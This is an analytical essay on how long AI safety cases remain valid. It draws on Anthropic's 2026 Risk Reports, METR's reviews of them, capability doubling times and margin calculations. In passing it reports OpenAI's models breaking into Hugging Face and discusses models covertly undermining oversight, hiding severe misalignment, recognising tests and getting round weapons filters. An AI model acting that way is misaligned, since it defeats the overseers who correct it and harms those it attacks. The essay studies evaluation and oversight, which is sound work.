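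In May 2026, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, the upper-bound formula would allow for about one in six of their colleagues saying yes. METR's most important objection was that the argument covered only full automation, when AI could greatly accelerate research well before that.

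METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate a key field. The lack of such reports is meaningful evidence because a released model has a vast number of users, and many of them would profit from automating their work. But this evidence arrives only after release, so it cannot support the decision to release a model. Waiting for such reports would also be a reckless way to test an inability claim when the first success could be a catastrophe.

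A month later, METR had the same problem with its own tests. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not establish an upper bound. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One reason was that Mythos 5 had sometimes misread subtle instructions and prioritised poorly in an open-ended research task. METR also thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic supported this.

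METR based its judgment partly on weaknesses it had seen and partly on an extrapolation. The weaknesses are evidence, but a model that shows poor judgment on one research task could still do better on another, or with a person correcting it.

### Anthropic's August argument about misalignment

Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August 2026, changed its rating of misalignment risk from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It covered the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. The argument consists of eight claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out how they fit together. Anthropic first divides the risk by type of misalignment, and then breaks down each type as

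risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in many situations | Very low | Not estimated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in some situations | Low (probability and harm combined) | – | Low |

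Two further claims are that Anthropic's list of eight pathways to catastrophe is good enough and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Most of Anthropic's case is about how the models behave and whether Anthropic would catch them misbehaving, but it relies on inability in two places. Its first claim, which supports many of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine human oversight without being noticed. The third row of the table also relies on inability. There, Anthropic reasons that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. The essay calls this reasoning more of a heuristic than an argument.

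Anthropic thought its claims, taken at face value, implied a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. According to Axios, the report says of Model 2 that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had also made Anthropic less sure that severe misalignment would be easy to spot, and it had not yet reviewed the records of the British institute's incident with Mythos 5.

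Anthropic lists four limitations: its first claim may be wrong, capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and misalignment that appears only in some situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Any of these could make the risk higher than the evidence suggests. That is a good reason for a more cautious rating, but it does not show that "low" is cautious enough.

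In the same report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered the contractor platforms that bypassed its biological-weapons filters. It added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts most of Anthropic's conclusions but objects to parts of the reasoning, including the second row of the table. If severe misalignment exists in many situations and nobody knows, then Anthropic's monitoring has already missed it and is unlikely to prevent much of the harm. As with skill and access, the factors should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Anthropic partly allows for this by claiming only that prevention is "somewhat likely", and the low risk in that row comes mostly from the first factor. Mowshowitz's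 objection to the list of pathways is harder to answer. Anthropic designed its defences with those eight pathways in mind, so their success against the eight is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth.

METR's review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

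METR therefore reached Anthropic's conclusion with a simpler argument, based on inability. This is the part of the case most likely to fail as models improve. If it does, METR will no longer agree with the conclusion unless the evidence about alignment and monitoring has become stronger by then.

### A threshold that models may already have crossed

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on a doubling of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses it when Anthropic sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. By early November, Anthropic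 told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed their early-warning threshold at the time. Unlike the earlier reversals, this finding concerns the same models as Anthropic's claim. If those models had crossed the threshold, the August statement was out of date when Anthropic published it.

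The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably accounting for most of the increase. The interval is about 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be well below or well above the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

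Measurements of Model 2's lead differ. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Thezvi suspects the index understates Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic built the model for internal work rather than general skills.

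Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress, which comes from better methods and more computing power. If AI improves only the methods, they have to advance about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a factor of about 12, which fits this estimate, although METR's criticism of the February survey is a reason not to trust such reports much.

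None of this contradicts Anthropic's claim in February that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research. But a model can multiply researchers' output without replacing them, and METR had said in May that the argument left out this possibility. The claim resembles Israel's judgment in 1973 that Egypt could not win a war, which was correct but did not rule out an attack.

Before the August report came out, Anthropic had also reworded its safety policy's thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Thezvi finds the first change acceptable but worries that the new weapons threshold covers only whether AI can replace scarce human experts. He expects any leading company to adjust a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it, and argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher. Some adjustments are sensible because the first version of a threshold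 is often badly specified, but once a threshold changes, nobody can tell how long a claim about the original version would have lasted.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose that a developer's best model is at a quarter of a capability threshold, and that the capability of its best models doubles every four months. The models will reach the threshold after two doublings, or eight months. If somebody then finds a better way to elicit the ability, and the model turns out to be twice as capable as the test showed, one doubling and four months remain. In general, with a threshold T, a measured capability C, a doubling time D, and a true capability g times the measured one, the time left is

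D × log₂(T / (g × C))

The doubling of ability every few months applies to the developer's newest model at any given time. A model that has already been released does not improve at that rate, although better scaffolding and further training can reduce its safety margin.

The result depends heavily on which published doubling time is used. METR originally found that time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, doubled every seven months. It later found generally similar rates on nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and robotics. The seven-month figure is now old, and the AI Security Institute's more recent estimate for cybersecurity is 4.7 months.

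| Doubling time | Time left at a quarter of the threshold | If the true level is twice as high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months (METR, 2025) | 14 months | 7 months |
| 4.7 months (AI Security Institute) | 9.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 months (the example above) | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3.5 months (METR's 2025 rate, doubled) | 7 months | 3.5 months |

The last row assumes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic also applies to time horizons. METR's interval for that acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3, which would give a doubling time of 2.3 to 5.4 months and a margin lasting about 5 to 11 months. The calculation is rough because a general index and a time horizon measure different things, but it shows that an expiry date can't be given to the week.

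Elicitation can matter more than the rate of progress. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, the larger token budget lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon sevenfold. A model that seemed to be at a quarter of a threshold with the smaller budget would have been at 1.75 times the threshold with the larger one. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a safety case based on the smaller budget would already have been almost four months out of date when it was written.

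A smooth doubling is also only an average. Thezvi describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress, and Anthropic lists sudden changes among the limitations. For some dangers the formula has no clear meaning, because nobody has a scale that defines "a quarter" of the ability to help a novice in a laboratory. And when a model passes nearly every test, the developer does not know C and cannot calculate a margin. Mythos 5 scored so well that METR could not establish an upper bound.

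### Comparing the remedies

Harder tasks address that last problem. Margins and retesting both depend on having a test that the best models fail. METR said in June that it would need to develop more hard tasks to bound Mythos 5's abilities by testing alone, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described models' abilities as getting harder to measure. Such tasks are slow to build, because measuring how difficult a month-long project is for people requires paying skilled people to spend a month on it, preferably several times.

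Harder tasks can also support an inability argument, but only if they are no harder than the real attack. Once a model passes every task easier than the attack, the argument no longer holds, even if the model fails tasks harder than the attack.

A wider margin is simple to adopt and covers errors that nobody has found yet, but it is expensive. The margin has to cover both elicitation error and progress until the next assessment, so the ratio of threshold to measured capability should be at least

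g × 2^(t / D)

where t is the time between assessments. Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. With six months between reports, a doubling time of 4.7 months, and a twofold elicitation error, the threshold would have to be about 4.8 times the measured capability. With the sevenfold error it would have to be 17 times, so the developer would need to give up the inability argument and have safeguards ready some 19 months before its models seemed likely to reach the threshold. Better elicitation is usually a cheaper way to get the same protection.

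Scheduled retesting reduces t and is the only one of these remedies that deals with progress after the test. It suits a developer that can still withdraw or restrict its model. But reviews can take as long as the interval they are meant to cover. METR's November review of the July models came almost four months after their assessment date. At the institute's rate, capability would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in that time.

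Developers also need to commit to a response when a safety case expires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. That flexibility may lead to better decisions in unforeseen cases, but it also means that an expired safety case does not automatically stop anything.

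Independent testers can catch mistakes that a developer has reason to overlook, such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no", but their value depends on access. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Access has improved, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes one of its researchers spending weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems.

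Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its reviews are some evidence that it is not too friendly, since it rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and cast doubt on the August position in November. But each time it also agreed that the risk was low or very low, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether that agreement reflects good judgment or closeness. The argument about authority is stronger, because a tester is a poor substitute for a regulator if the company can end its access at will.

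Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and let readers judge it. Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Everyone could also see which evaluators do good work. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly proposes that companies publish a review of the evidence and of their biggest problems instead of an argument that they are safe. They would then have less reason to leave out evidence that hurts their case.

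For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers catch up. This concern is reasonable and hard to avoid, because data on how a company speeds up its research are useful to competitors for the same reason they are informative about risk. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Cotra most wants readers to be able to form their own view in such cases. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let somebody other than METR examine the evidence without giving it to the company's rivals.
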